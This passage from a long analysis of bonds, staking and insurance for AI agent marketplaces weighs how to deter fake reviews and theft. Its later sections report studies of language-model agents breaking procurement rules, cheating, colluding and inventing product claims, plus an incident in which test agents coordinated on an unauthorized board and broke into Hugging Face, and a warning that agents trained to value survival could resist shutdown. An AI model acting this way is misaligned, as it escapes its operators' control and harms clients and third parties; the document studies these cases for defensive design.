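Some of the flagged reviews lower the scores of the agents that receive them. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowers the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raises it by a median of about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the activity may be automated filler rather than self-promotion. The cost figures do not depend on the flags and would hold even if every flagged reviewer were genuine.

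### What the registry could change

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each kind of rating and a median or trimmed average instead of a plain mean. They would also cap the influence of each reviewer (one on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times) and of each group of reviewers with a common funder. They would use a standard test to separate working agents from reserved names, and require feedback to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Reviewers can now claim a payment without anyone checking. On Base, 92.6 percent of the records with such a claim came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without one.

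Xiong and colleagues also want influence to cost money. A reviewer could post a stake and lose it if someone successfully disputes the review, or a review could count for more if the reviewer had paid the agent more. They have not built or tested any of these changes.

Requiring a real payment raises the cost of faking a job by less than the amount paid, because an operator that pays itself gets most of the money back. If each sham client pays the invoice agent its usual $100 service charge and the marketplace keeps a 5 percent commission, 1,200 false jobs cost the operator $6,000. Without a commission, they cost little more than the network fees.

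### What a deposit adds to the cost

Suppose the marketplace requires the $8,500 bond from the previous section. If only agents have to post it, the impostor needs one bond, and its forty sham clients are still free. If everyone who leaves a rating also has to post one, a hundred false identities tie up $850,000.

The impostor has to raise $850,000 to deposit for the hundred identities, but gets it back. Over six months, the lost interest comes to $21,250 at 5 percent a year, or $51,000 at the 1 percent a month that the invoice agent's operator can earn elsewhere. A nonrefundable fee of $8,500 per identity would cost the impostor the full $850,000, but no honest bakery would pay that fee to review an invoice agent.

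The lock-up cost also depends on the asset. Gatta and colleagues note that stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, are expensive to lock up if the owner could otherwise lend them out. They also suggest paying operators a return on their deposits, but this makes sham identities cheaper too. If the marketplace paid 4 percent a year and the impostor could earn 5 percent elsewhere, a hundred identities would cost only $4,250 for six months.

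A patient impostor may not need $850,000 to post bonds for a hundred false reviewers. If a rating still counts after the reviewer has withdrawn its bond, the impostor can reuse the same $8,500 for each reviewer in turn. At a week each, a hundred reviewers would take just under two years and cost about $820 in interest at 5 percent. A marketplace can prevent this by counting a rating only while the reviewer's bond is in place.

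*Improving JoinMarket's resistance to sybil attacks using fidelity bonds* (Belcher, 2019) compares locking up bitcoins with destroying them. JoinMarket is a marketplace where people pay others, called makers, to combine Bitcoin transactions with theirs so that outsiders can't tell whose coins went where. If one spy controls all the makers in a transaction, the customer loses that privacy. Belcher calculated that under his proposal, such a spy would have to lock up 30,000 to 80,000 bitcoins for months or destroy 45 to 120. Destroying one bitcoin was therefore as great a sacrifice as locking up about 670 for months.

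### When a returnable bond stops a patient faker

A returnable bond stops a patient faker only if the marketplace punishes sham ratings or if capital is scarce. If the marketplace punishes only theft, it has no reason to keep the bonds of a hundred sham reviewers who never stole anything.

Suppose the rules do make a sham rating an offence, and the marketplace proves it against 5 percent of the false identities within six months. The impostor then expects to lose five bonds, or $42,500, which is twice what it loses in interest at 5 percent. If the marketplace may also seize all of the same operator's bonds, a single discovery could cost $850,000. But the marketplace would need much better evidence than a shared funder, or it could take the deposits of people who merely use the same exchange.

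Some fakers have plenty of capital to lock up. Dave (2019), a contributor to the JoinMarket discussion, quotes the observation that long-term holders of bitcoin can get time-locked bonds "essentially for free", since they had no plans to spend the coins. He counts this as an advantage because he expects most honest makers to have idle savings they could use. A wealthy spy with idle savings would benefit in the same way.

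People without savings could rent someone else's coins. Blummer (2019) welcomed the prospect of a market in which owners lock up coins for others in return for a payment. Belcher at first replied to worries about renting that the rent is itself a sacrifice. Another contributor asked whether the rent is still a sacrifice if the renter earns it back in fees from the marketplace, and Belcher conceded the point. Sham agent identities might likewise cover their rent by doing a little paid work.

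### Turning money into standing

Some schemes go beyond a fixed deposit and give identities with larger stakes more standing, such as more weight for their ratings or a higher place in search results. The formula that converts stake into standing determines whether someone can gain by splitting one stake among many identities.

Suppose a stake of s dollars counts as s raised to the power k. If someone divides a total of S dollars equally among n identities, their combined standing is

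n · (S/n)^k = n^(1−k) · S^k.

Splitting therefore increases standing if k is below 1, doesn't change it if k is 1, and reduces it if k is above 1.

| Rule | One stake of $10,000 | A hundred stakes of $100 | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (k = 0.5) | 100 | 1,000 | Ten times the standing |
| Proportional (k = 1) | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| k = 1.3 | about 158,000 | about 40,000 | A quarter of the standing |
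| Square (k = 2) | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | A hundredth of the standing |

A square-root rule appeals to designers who don't want the rich to dominate, since an operator has to stake a hundred times as much to get ten times the standing. It works if each operator can have only one identity. If identities are free, an operator can gain standing by splitting the same stake among many of them, which the stake is supposed to prevent.

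For JoinMarket, Belcher set a bond's standing to the square of the coins in it. In his example, which Wandersleb (2019) quotes in a reply, an honest maker with X coins puts them all in one bond and gets a standing of X². A spy posing as five makers has to divide X coins among five bonds. Each is worth X²/25, so together they are worth X²/5, and the spy earns a fifth of the honest maker's fees. Belcher regarded the square as the only part of the scheme that protects against Sybil identities. If standing were proportional to coins, honest makers would have no advantage, because splitting the coins would not reduce the spy's total standing.

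The drawback of squaring the stake is inequality, since a maker with ten times the coins has a hundred times the standing. *Fidelity Bond*, a later description of the scheme, gives 1.3 as the default exponent, so a sacrifice of 5 bitcoins is worth about 8.1 and one of 6 is worth about 10.3. With this exponent, ten times the coins bring about twenty times the standing, but a maker who splits a stake in five still loses more than a third of its standing.

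An exponent above 1 suits JoinMarket because the spy has to appear as several makers at once. An impostor in the market for invoice agents needs many clients to vouch for it but only one agent to steal. If the marketplace applied the exponent only to agents' stakes, it would encourage the impostor to put all its money behind one agent, which it already wants to do. The marketplace has to apply the exponent to reviewers' stakes to make fake ratings expensive.

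The number of ratings is a poor substitute for money. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer's proposal for combining an agent's ERC-8004 records from several blockchains, lowers the scores of agents with few ratings. It multiplies the quality score by a factor that rises from 0.5 for one rating to 1 for 1,024. But at the fee that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base, 1,024 ratings cost $2.76.

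### Counting the time that money has been locked

A newcomer can match the invoice agent's bond at once, but not the two years that the money has been at risk. A scheme can therefore multiply the stake by the time it has been in place. After 24 months, the invoice agent's bond counts for $8,500 × 24 months = 204,000 dollar-months. To reach the same standing within a month, a newcomer has to lock up $204,000. If the marketplace ignores anything above $8,500 per identity, the newcomer, however rich, has to wait two years.

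To create a fidelity bond in JoinMarket, a maker locks coins at an address that nobody can spend from until a set date. The bond's value depends on the interest the maker gives up by then. The bond counts as soon as the Bitcoin network confirms the transaction, so a newcomer can gain standing at once by committing to wait. The bond makes an identity cost money, but nobody can confiscate the coins for bad behavior, so the invoice agent's clients would need something else to deter theft.

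Counting only time already served gives better protection against a sudden impostor but less against one that plans ahead, because many identities can age at the same time. At 5 percent a year, keeping an $8,500 bond in place for two years costs $850 in interest. Someone could prepare a stock of such identities, leave them idle, and sell them later to people in a hurry. To discourage this, a marketplace can count only the months in which an agent worked for clients who had themselves posted a stake.

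### Letting established members vouch for newcomers

Rules that favor large, old stakes are hard on honest newcomers. One way to admit them sooner is to let an established member stake its own standing on a newcomer and lose some of it if the newcomer cheats. *TAP* describes plans for a similar rule, under which an agent that delegates work to another takes a proportional penalty if the other misbehaves.

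Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, designed a system with vouching stakes and a probation period for new members. Members can put their reputation at risk but cannot transfer it, and the system destroys whatever they lose. Prost contrasts this with Steemit, a blockchain social network where people can buy influence because larger stakes give votes more weight. In Prost's simulations, which used artificial data, networks of fake identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale, but the ranking of honest members also became less accurate. Staked criticisms were rarely settled, because the evidence was seldom available. Prost has not implemented the system.

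Vouching fails if the same standing can back too many newcomers. The invoice agent's record is worth $4,000 to its operator. If the agent vouches for ten newcomers that can each steal $10,000, they can steal $100,000 in total while only $4,000 of standing is at risk. A dishonest operator could own all eleven agents. To avoid this, a scheme has to set aside a separate part of the vouching member's standing for each newcomer.

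### Limiting payments to the trust that real clients extend

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this idea to payments. It represents trust as a network of one-way links between agents, and each link has a monetary limit. A client can pay a provider only if the links from one to the other, directly or through intermediaries, have enough room for the whole payment.

Suppose a bakery trusts a mill up to $4,000, the mill trusts an impostor up to $3,000, and a printer also trusts the impostor up to $2,000. The bakery can pay the impostor at most $3,000 by way of the mill. All the honest firms together can have at most $5,000 at risk, because only those two links lead from honest firms to the impostor. The impostor can add ten thousand false identities that trust each other without limit, but the total stays at $5,000. In general,

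money that honest agents have at risk ≤ total limit of the links from honest to dishonest agents.

Ordinary scores cannot give this guarantee. A symmetric reputation rule uses only the pattern of ratings, not who gave them, so a faker can copy the whole pattern with invented participants. Prost cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no such rule can resist these Sybil identities. AgentValve avoids the problem by starting from the particular client who wants to pay.

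Each payment reserves some of the trust on the links it uses, so two payments cannot rely on the same trust at once. If the client is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the client's direct link to the provider grows by the amount of the payment. If the client complains, the reserved trust is permanently lost. If the client says nothing before a deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again, but the direct link does not grow.

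A new provider gets its first link from one of a few participants that everyone trusts from the start. It pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so a hundred false identities with $8,500 of initial trust each would cost $850,000. An honest newcomer can start with $500 and grow. If one client pays it $500 twice, then $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $8,000, and is satisfied each time, the direct link between them reaches $16,000.

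An impostor can work up through the same limits by paying a $500 fee and handling six real jobs honestly, then steal $10,000 on the seventh. The limits protect clients from providers with invented customers, but not from one that earns their trust in order to steal from them, so the invoice agent would still need a bond.

### How AgentValve performed in tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. It had 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, and the median link allowed about $12. They added up to 10,000 false identities to each of several groups they treated as dishonest. Under a policy that counted all positive feedback, the money at risk grew in step with the number of identities. With AgentValve, it stayed at the original limit. This confirms that the program's behavior matches the mathematics, but the policy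 used for comparison had no limit and was therefore easy to beat.

To test usefulness, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 payments on the Ethereum network. No route had enough room for 44 of them. Half of the payments went through with the most generous settings reported, and only 13 did with the tightest. On an artificial network with 8,192 participants and six outgoing links each, nearly all payments went through when the system could use two or more routes of up to eight steps. AgentValve may therefore work well in a busy market, but it would turn away much honest business in a young one.

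A payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees. This is negligible for a $10,000 transfer, but many agents' payments are smaller than the fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 66 million agent payments worth $6.1 million in total, an average of about 9 cents each.

*Anduin* uses the same kind of network to produce ratings instead of payment limits. A provider's rating depends on the payment paths that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. The cost of faking a rating is therefore tied to real trade, though real attackers may find cheaper methods than the simulated ones.

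Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, not total losses over time. If clients don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the links become available again and the provider can repeat it. This matters for the invoice agent, whose thefts can take time to surface. Malicious buyers can also use up honest agents' trust with false complaints. The damage cannot exceed a fixed multiple of what those buyers have paid to honest agents, but the buyers may get some of that money back through refunds. They can also block links by repeatedly leaving payments unresolved until the deadline.

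### Records that change hands

All these defenses make it harder to build a false record, but an impostor can still buy a real one. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a transferable token. When the owner transfers it, the registry clears the address that receives clients' payments, but the ratings stay with the agent's ID number.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models this problem with firms whose only asset is their name and clients who cannot see when the owner changes. In the model, names always find buyers, and there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. If only honest sellers bought them, clients would trust those names completely, and cheats would then find the names very attractive. In a later version of the model, presented in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

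In the invoice agent example, the record is worth $4,000 to an honest buyer because it saves the year and a half needed to build one. A thief can use the record to steal $10,000, and has a 20 percent chance that the theft won't be proven and it will still own a record worth $4,000. Without a bond, the record is therefore worth $10,800 to the thief, which can easily outbid the honest buyer. If the new owner has to post a bond of $8,500, the thief can expect to lose $6,800 of it, which reduces the record's value to the thief to $4,000. With any larger bond, the honest buyer can outbid the thief. The marketplace must require the new owner's bond before it accepts the transfer.

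Telling clients about a sale may change less than expected. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) consider firms whose owners have to retire and whose customers can see that the owner has changed. In equilibrium, customers stay because they expect the new owner to be good too, and a good firm sells at a premium. Hakenes and Peitz argue that loyal customers are worth more to an owner who treats them well. In the running example, this is true only if the bond is above $8,500.

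One argument for allowing sales is that an operator about to close would still have a reason to stay honest, because it could lose the price of its name. Filipovich (2000) tested this argument in several theoretical economies and found that trade in names did not improve what buyers received, and could make it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that good sellers have a better chance of selling their trademarks when they retire, but that the trade can reduce what a reputation earns them while they work. Both papers model firms, so they can't settle the question for agents.

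*TAP* bans sales by making the identity impossible to transfer, and acknowledges that this also prevents legitimate sales. An operator can still hand over the cryptographic key that controls the identity, or sell the whole company. Unlike a token sale, the sale of a key leaves no public trace. A marketplace may therefore do better to permit open transfers, mark the date of each on the record, and show ratings from before and after it separately. A transfer is not in itself a sign of fraud. On Base, an account linked to the platform Nookplot had passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it received at registration, apparently just to distribute them.

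### A new model behind an old name

An agent can change completely without changing owners. The operator of the invoice agent might replace the AI model that reads the invoices with a cheaper one that sometimes pays the same bill twice. The agent would still have the same name, bond and record of 1,200 good results. In ERC-8004, an owner can replace the agent's description under the same number, and can change the model without changing the description.

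In the record, the absence of theft is mostly evidence about the operator, while correct payments to the right suppliers are mostly evidence about the software, which includes the model, its instructions and the tools it uses. A marketplace can track the two separately. Proved thefts and forfeited bonds should follow the operator to all its agents, including new ones, while accuracy ratings should be labelled with the version of the software that earned them. *TAP* does part of this by keeping a penalty on an agent's main identity even if the owner disconnects the account where the offence took place.

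The bond should follow the operator as well, because the operator decides whether to steal and bears the loss. The bond gives clients little assurance that a new model is accurate. To address that, the operator could run the new version on a few hundred old invoices and publish the results, or accept a limit of $1,000 per client until the new version has its own record. If the software runs on secure hardware, the hardware can attest which code is in use. An operator that rents its model from another company may not know when that company changes the model.

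If every update wiped out the record for accuracy, operators would put off repairing faults, and clients would get older and less secure software. Frequent changes to the description don't prove much either. Xiong and colleagues found that 15 percent of the agents on Base had changed the link to their description after registration, but across the three blockchains most updates came within a day of registration, which suggests that owners were still setting up their agents.

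### How false and secondhand records show

Sham reviewers who post bonds tend to leave financial traces. Their deposits may come from one source, arrive within a few days of each other, and be withdrawn together once the agent has found a large client. An assessor can recalculate the agent's score, counting all reviewers with a common funder as one. If almost none of the score remains, the record needs a closer look, though not automatically a penalty.

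It also helps to compare what the record cost with what it gives access to. Suppose 40 reviewers have each posted a $100 bond that they may withdraw after a month. If tying up money costs 1 percent a month, their ratings cost $40 to fake, which is far too little to justify handing the agent $10,000. If withdrawn bonds still count, faking the ratings costs even less.

When an agent's record passes to a new owner, the agent's behavior changes. A new payment address, a transfer of the token or a change in working hours may be innocent. But if the agent also starts looking for much larger clients in the same month, the marketplace should return it to a newcomer's limits until the new owner has posted a bond. A change of model leads to more duplicate payments and corrections, while the operator and payment address stay the same. An average of 1,200 old results will hide this increase for months,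 so the marketplace should show the last fifty jobs separately.

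## Choosing who posts the stake and in what asset

The condition for an adequate bond, S ≥ G/p − V, assumes that whoever loses the stake also decides whether to steal. That is true when the invoice agent's operator posts its own $8,500. But if the money comes from a wallet that the agent controls, from the developer of the agent's underlying AI model, or from an outside backer such as an insurer, the party that loses the stake may not be the one that decides whether to steal.

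| Who posts | Who bears the loss | What that party can change | What it knows about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, from its own wallet | Whoever could otherwise have withdrawn the money | Its conduct, if its training or instructions make the loss count | The job in hand |
| The operator | The operator | The choice of model, payment limits, monitoring, and whether to steal | Its clients, its logs and its own intentions |
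| The model's developer | The developer | Training and safeguards, for every operator at once | Test results, but little about each operator's clients |
| An outside backer | The backer, unless it recovers the money from the operator | Prices, conditions and whom it backs | Claims against many operators, but not what any one of them intends |

### Money in the agent's own wallet

Xu (2026) proposes in *The Agent Economy* that agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, pay for their own computing and trade as the economic equals of people. Because a new agent has no savings, Xu would let agents pledge their reputation as collateral, with damage to that reputation as the penalty for default. This would add no deterrence for the invoice agent, because the condition already counts its $4,000 record as V. A client who had lost $10,000 also couldn't recover any of that money from the damaged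 record.

Suppose instead that the agent has earned $8,500 and keeps it in a wallet. If the operator can withdraw the money, it is effectively the operator's stake. If nobody can, seizing it hurts no person and affects the agent only if something in its training or instructions makes the balance matter. Xu accepts that machines have no drive to prosper and that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way". Xu proposes automatic enforcement by smart contracts, but taking the money automatically does not give the agent a reason to avoid losing it.

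*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that training an agent to protect its money could create hazardous conflicts of interest between the agent and the person it works for. An invoice agent trained this way might withhold a legitimate payment because it could lose its bond if it made a mistake. Training an agent to value its own freedom, so that the threat of shutdown deters it, could lead it to resist being shut down.

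### Experiments with fines and penalties

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on whether penalties change what language-model agents do. They used imaginary money and points, and nearly all tested fines, lost sales or other sanctions instead of deposits.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Each model answered 25 times under each set of conditions. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied in 34 percent of runs. With a likely audit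 and a fine of $7,200, compliance returned to 100 percent. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100 to 48 percent under the small fine, whereas five of the twelve models complied every time with or without that fine.

Gemini's answers fit the deterrence condition, since breaking the rule saved $2,400, more than the expected fine. They also suggest that a bond that is too small can be worse than none if the agent knows about it, because a stated penalty encourages the agent to compare the fine with the gain in a way that a plain prohibition does not. Okamoto and colleagues advise operators to leave penalty figures out of the instructions for such models. The company would have paid the fine in this experiment, so the models were weighing their employer's money rather than their own.

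Models respond more reliably to stated payoffs than to payoffs they have to work out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and distorted reports under two audit rules. One rule rewarded honesty and the other rewarded concealment. When the models were shown each option's expected payoff, they nearly always chose the profitable one. When they were given only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

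An agent may also fail to connect a loss with its own conduct. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated online merchants run by four language models in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Merchants that invented product features drew complaints, lost reputation and then lost sales. After each fall in reputation, some merchants received a reminder to watch their reputation and sales, while others received a neutral note. The reminder never mentioned honesty. With the neutral note, the penalty barely changed how much the merchants invented. With the reminder and a memory of earlier losses, the invented share of the features they added was lower than among merchants that faced no penalty, by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented most and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

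*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) simulated a contest in which ten models earned points by posting internet memes. Some harmful posts were removed, and the agents that posted them lost points. In the round after a removal, agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent after a clean round. This does not prove that removals made agents worse, because agents that post more harmful memes also have more posts removed. Another result is a clearer warning against threatening an agent with ruin. When agents were told they had to earn enough to stay in the simulation, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average, even though harmful memes earned less on average than harmless ones.

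The prospect of being caught also affects some models more than others. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a note that a human would review every file change cut Kimi K3's cheating from 95 to 43 percent but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen models. A threat of shutdown had no effect on cheating. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that a points penalty did not reliably stop agents that were already colluding, but it cites an earlier study in which forfeitable honesty deposits reduced collusion.

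Public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, give conflicting results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that letting agents punish each other did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players could join a group with sanctions, and Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people do. But it used rewards more than punishments, whereas people mostly punish.

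These results are too mixed for a marketplace to assume that a bond will influence an agent directly. An operator can check its own model by running the same test jobs with and without a mention of the bond.

### A break-in without a financial motive

Some harmful conduct earns nobody any money. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

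The deterrence condition is of little use here because there is no sum of money to enter as G. A fine on the agents' wallets would have influenced them only if they had expected it to affect what they were pursuing. A bond from OpenAI could have given the company another reason to isolate its tests properly. OpenAI could also change the models themselves. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Because OpenAI had no bond at risk, the case cannot show how large a bond would have had to be.

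### What the operator can do about the risk

A penalty works most dependably through the operator, who loses the bond and decides how the agent works. Suppose the marketplace treats paying a forged invoice as an offence, even if the operator never intended it. The agent makes a $10,000 mistake of this kind once in 50 months on average with its present model, but would make one only once in 200 months with a better model. Each mistake costs the operator an average of 0.8 × ($8,500 + $4,000) = $10,000, so the better model saves it $150 a month. Without the bond, the saving would be only $48, and the operator might not pay for the upgrade.

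In the purchasing experiment, overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent depending on the model, and neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions predicted which models would comply. A claim of urgency reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve models when the instructions mentioned only that the regulation existed and that enforcement was weak. An operator can hold rushed payments until a person approves them. It can also ask the agent to double-check its choice, which often corrected violations in the experiment and left most compliant answers unchanged.

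Reading the agent's stated reasons also helps, since agents mentioned the rule in 96 percent of the violations. But two of the four most compliant models had the highest shares of violations in which they did not mention it. An operator that switches to a more compliant model may therefore need to rely less on the agent's explanations and more on checking the payments.

### When the operator cannot pay

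Without a bond, legal liability often gives operators too little reason to prevent harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a party that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause treats its own assets as the most it can lose, so it takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover harm that victims would otherwise bear.

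Suppose the company operating the invoice agent has $2,000 in the bank, and a client entrusts it with $40,000. For $400 a year, the company could add a check that lowers the yearly chance of losing the client's money from 3 percent to 1 percent. The check would reduce the expected loss by $800 a year, which is more than it costs. But even if the client can always prove its loss, the company can lose only its $2,000, so the check reduces the company's own expected loss by only $40 a year.

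If the owners add a bond of $8,500, the company has $10,500 at risk. The check then saves it $210, still less than the check costs. The company would break even on the check only with $20,000 at risk. A deposit paid in advance stops the operator from moving that money out of reach, but it solves Shavell's problem only up to the amount deposited.

### A stake from the model's developer

An operator can replace a model that keeps making mistakes, but usually only the developer can repair it. A developer's stake could cover faults that appear across many operators. It should not cover theft by operators, because an operator that stole would then lose only its track record.

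After a loss, it is often difficult to tell whether the model or the operator was at fault. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the operator may blame the model, and the developer may blame the operator's instructions or its failure to set a payment limit. The developer knows how the model performed in tests, but not whether an operator has connected it to an account holding $500 or $500,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers often disclaim responsibility for losses from the use of their products.

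A developer can also face many claims at once. If 1,000 invoice agents run on the same model and an update makes them all accept a new kind of forgery, their clients could lose $10 million in a day. A developer's stake of $1 million would cover a tenth of that loss.

### When someone else's money is at risk

An operator that lacks $8,500 can ask a backer to post it. A surety promises to pay the victim and normally has the right to recover the money from the operator. An insurer charges a premium and usually bears the loss itself, above a deductible that the operator pays. Investors may also lend the operator a stake in return for a share of its fees, but they lose the stake if the agent breaks the rules.

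Backing of this kind can protect the client, but it weakens the deterrent through moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. If an insurer posts the whole bond and cannot recover it, a thief expects to lose only 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200 from its record, against a gain of $10,000. A deductible of $2,000 raises the expected loss to $4,800, still less than the gain. A surety's right of recovery restores the deterrent only if the operator has money to recover. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, which keeps the deterrent but leaves a robbed client without compensation.

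In Shavell's analysis, compulsory insurance can lead to proper care if insurers can observe how careful each party is and set premiums accordingly, but otherwise it can lead to less care than no insurance. A backer of invoice agents would therefore need access to the operator's payment limits and logs, and the right to withdraw its backing when the operator becomes less careful.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

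*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines escrow, collateral and outside backing in the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for settling payments for agents' work. The rules separate the agent's fee from the client's money. The fee always stays in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. When the agent also has to handle the client's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can add a guarantee, taking on the risk for a price.

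For the invoice agent, the client and operator would first sign an agreement that defines success. The client puts the $100 service charge in escrow, and the operator asks an underwriter to cover the $10,000. The underwriter either refuses or sets a premium for the client to pay and an amount of collateral for the operator to post. Once both have done so, the agent receives the client's money, pays the suppliers and submits the receipts. If the evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers, the operator can lose its collateral and the underwriter reimburses the client up to an agreed limit. If the operator refuses to post collateral, the client can still proceed, but without the guarantee.

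To test the standard, Hua and colleagues used a simple pricing rule. Let M be the client's money and p̂ the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The operator posts a share σ of M as collateral, where

σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p̂ − m))),

and the client pays

premium = p̂ · (1 − σ) · M · (1 + λ).

The collateral rises with the estimated risk and reaches half of M when p̂ equals m. A larger s makes the collateral rise more sharply around that point. The markup λ covers the underwriter's costs and profit. With m = 0.2, s = 10 and a markup of 10 percent, the terms for a $10,000 job are as follows.

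| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral from the operator | Premium from the client |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,301 | $96 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $1,100 |
| 40% | $8,808 | $524 |

The premium is lower at 40 percent than at 20 percent because the operator's collateral covers most of the loss. An agent with a good record would be near the top row, where the $1,301 collateral is far too small to deter a $10,000 theft. The rule prices failures at their expected rate and does not account for an operator's temptation to steal.

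Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. When the underwriter knew the risks exactly and charged no markup, clients chose cover for 45 percent of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61 percent, not counting premiums. At a markup of 100 percent, they chose cover for 13 percent of jobs, and their average loss fell by 24 percent. An underwriter that charges no markup can expect only to break even, and this one finished $1,412 in debt. With a 10 percent markup, it finished with $3,419. When it failed to detect any risk, it charged no premium, clients chose cover for 82 percent of jobs, and it lost $67,483.

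Failures also fell by 12 to 23 percent, depending on the markup, because some providers refused to post collateral and some clients then cancelled the job. The simulation fixed each provider's chance of failure, so no provider could respond to the collateral by taking more care. It tests whether the payments add up under invented failure rates, and it cannot show whether collateral deters misconduct.

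### How an insurer could price an agent

Hua and colleagues regard estimating the risk as the main obstacle. According to Xu and colleagues, the name of the model is a poor guide, because a model that is harmless when it reads files for an analyst may be ruinous when it moves money. They propose to price each job from the client's exposure, the type of task and the log of the agent's actions. The insurer's expected payment is

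L = c · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(X − D, 0), K)],

where c is the chance of a claim, v measures how clearly the log ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss that the insured party keeps. X is the size of the loss, D the deductible and K the most the insurer will pay. E stands for the average over possible losses. Suppose the invoice agent has a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 and its log leaves no doubt about the cause. With a deductible of $1,000, a limit of $8,000 and a retained share of 10 percent, the expected payment is 0.01 × 0.9 × $8,000 = $72 per job. The premium also has to cover the insurer's costs and the risk of unusually large losses.

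In a simulated portfolio, this method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job. A flat price for each product had overcharged low-risk clients by $17,000 to $20,000 and undercharged some financial clients by up to $55,000. The researchers assigned the portfolio's losses using their own rules because no history of settled claims against AI agents exists yet. The $569 error is relative to those assigned losses, and real claims could differ from them widely.

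The logs can also help prevent losses. Using 1,000 real logs from coding agents, Xu and colleagues estimated that reviewing or blocking an action whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost would reduce the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. An accurate premium alone would have moved those losses to the insurer without reducing them.

Insuring more operators does not protect an insurer against a failure that affects all of them at once. Suppose claims average $100 per operator in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 2 percent chance that a faulty model update raises the average to $5,000. The expected claim is $198. An insurer that collects this from 1,000 operators has $198,000 to meet $5 million of claims in the bad year. With 10,000 operators, both premiums and claims are ten times larger. Xu and colleagues suggest coverage limits, exclusions, reinsurance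 or a public backstop for such losses.

For the invoice agent, it makes sense to divide the risk among the operator, an insurer and the developer. The $8,500 stake against theft should be the operator's own money, and no insurer should reimburse its loss. Insurance with a deductible can cover honest mistakes, and the developer can be liable for faults that its model causes across many operators.

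### Choosing the asset

The value of a bond matters when the operator considers stealing and again when the client claims compensation. If the client's losses would be in dollars, a dollar stablecoin is a reasonable choice, because a bond of $8,500 should still be worth about $8,500 at both times. The marketplace has to check that the stablecoin's issuer holds enough reserves to redeem it.

A marketplace may prefer bonds in its own token, since requiring operators to post it creates demand. Suppose the bond is 8,500 tokens worth $1 each. News of several thefts then drives the price down to 20 cents, leaving every operator's bond worth $1,700. The expected penalty for stealing $10,000 falls from $10,000 to 0.8 × ($1,700 + $4,000) = $4,560, so theft becomes attractive just as clients are losing confidence. To have $8,500 left after such a fall, the marketplace would have had to require $42,500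 at the start. A thief whose own offence causes the fall suffers from it too, but could offset the loss by betting against the token beforehand. The robbed client would still receive only $1,700.

Interest-bearing collateral makes the bond cheaper for honest operators. At 4 percent a year, $8,500 earns about $28 a month, which reduces the invoice agent's monthly lock-up cost from $85 to $57. But the interest usually comes from lending the money out. If the borrower defaults, or if withdrawals take a month, the bond may not be available when the client needs it.

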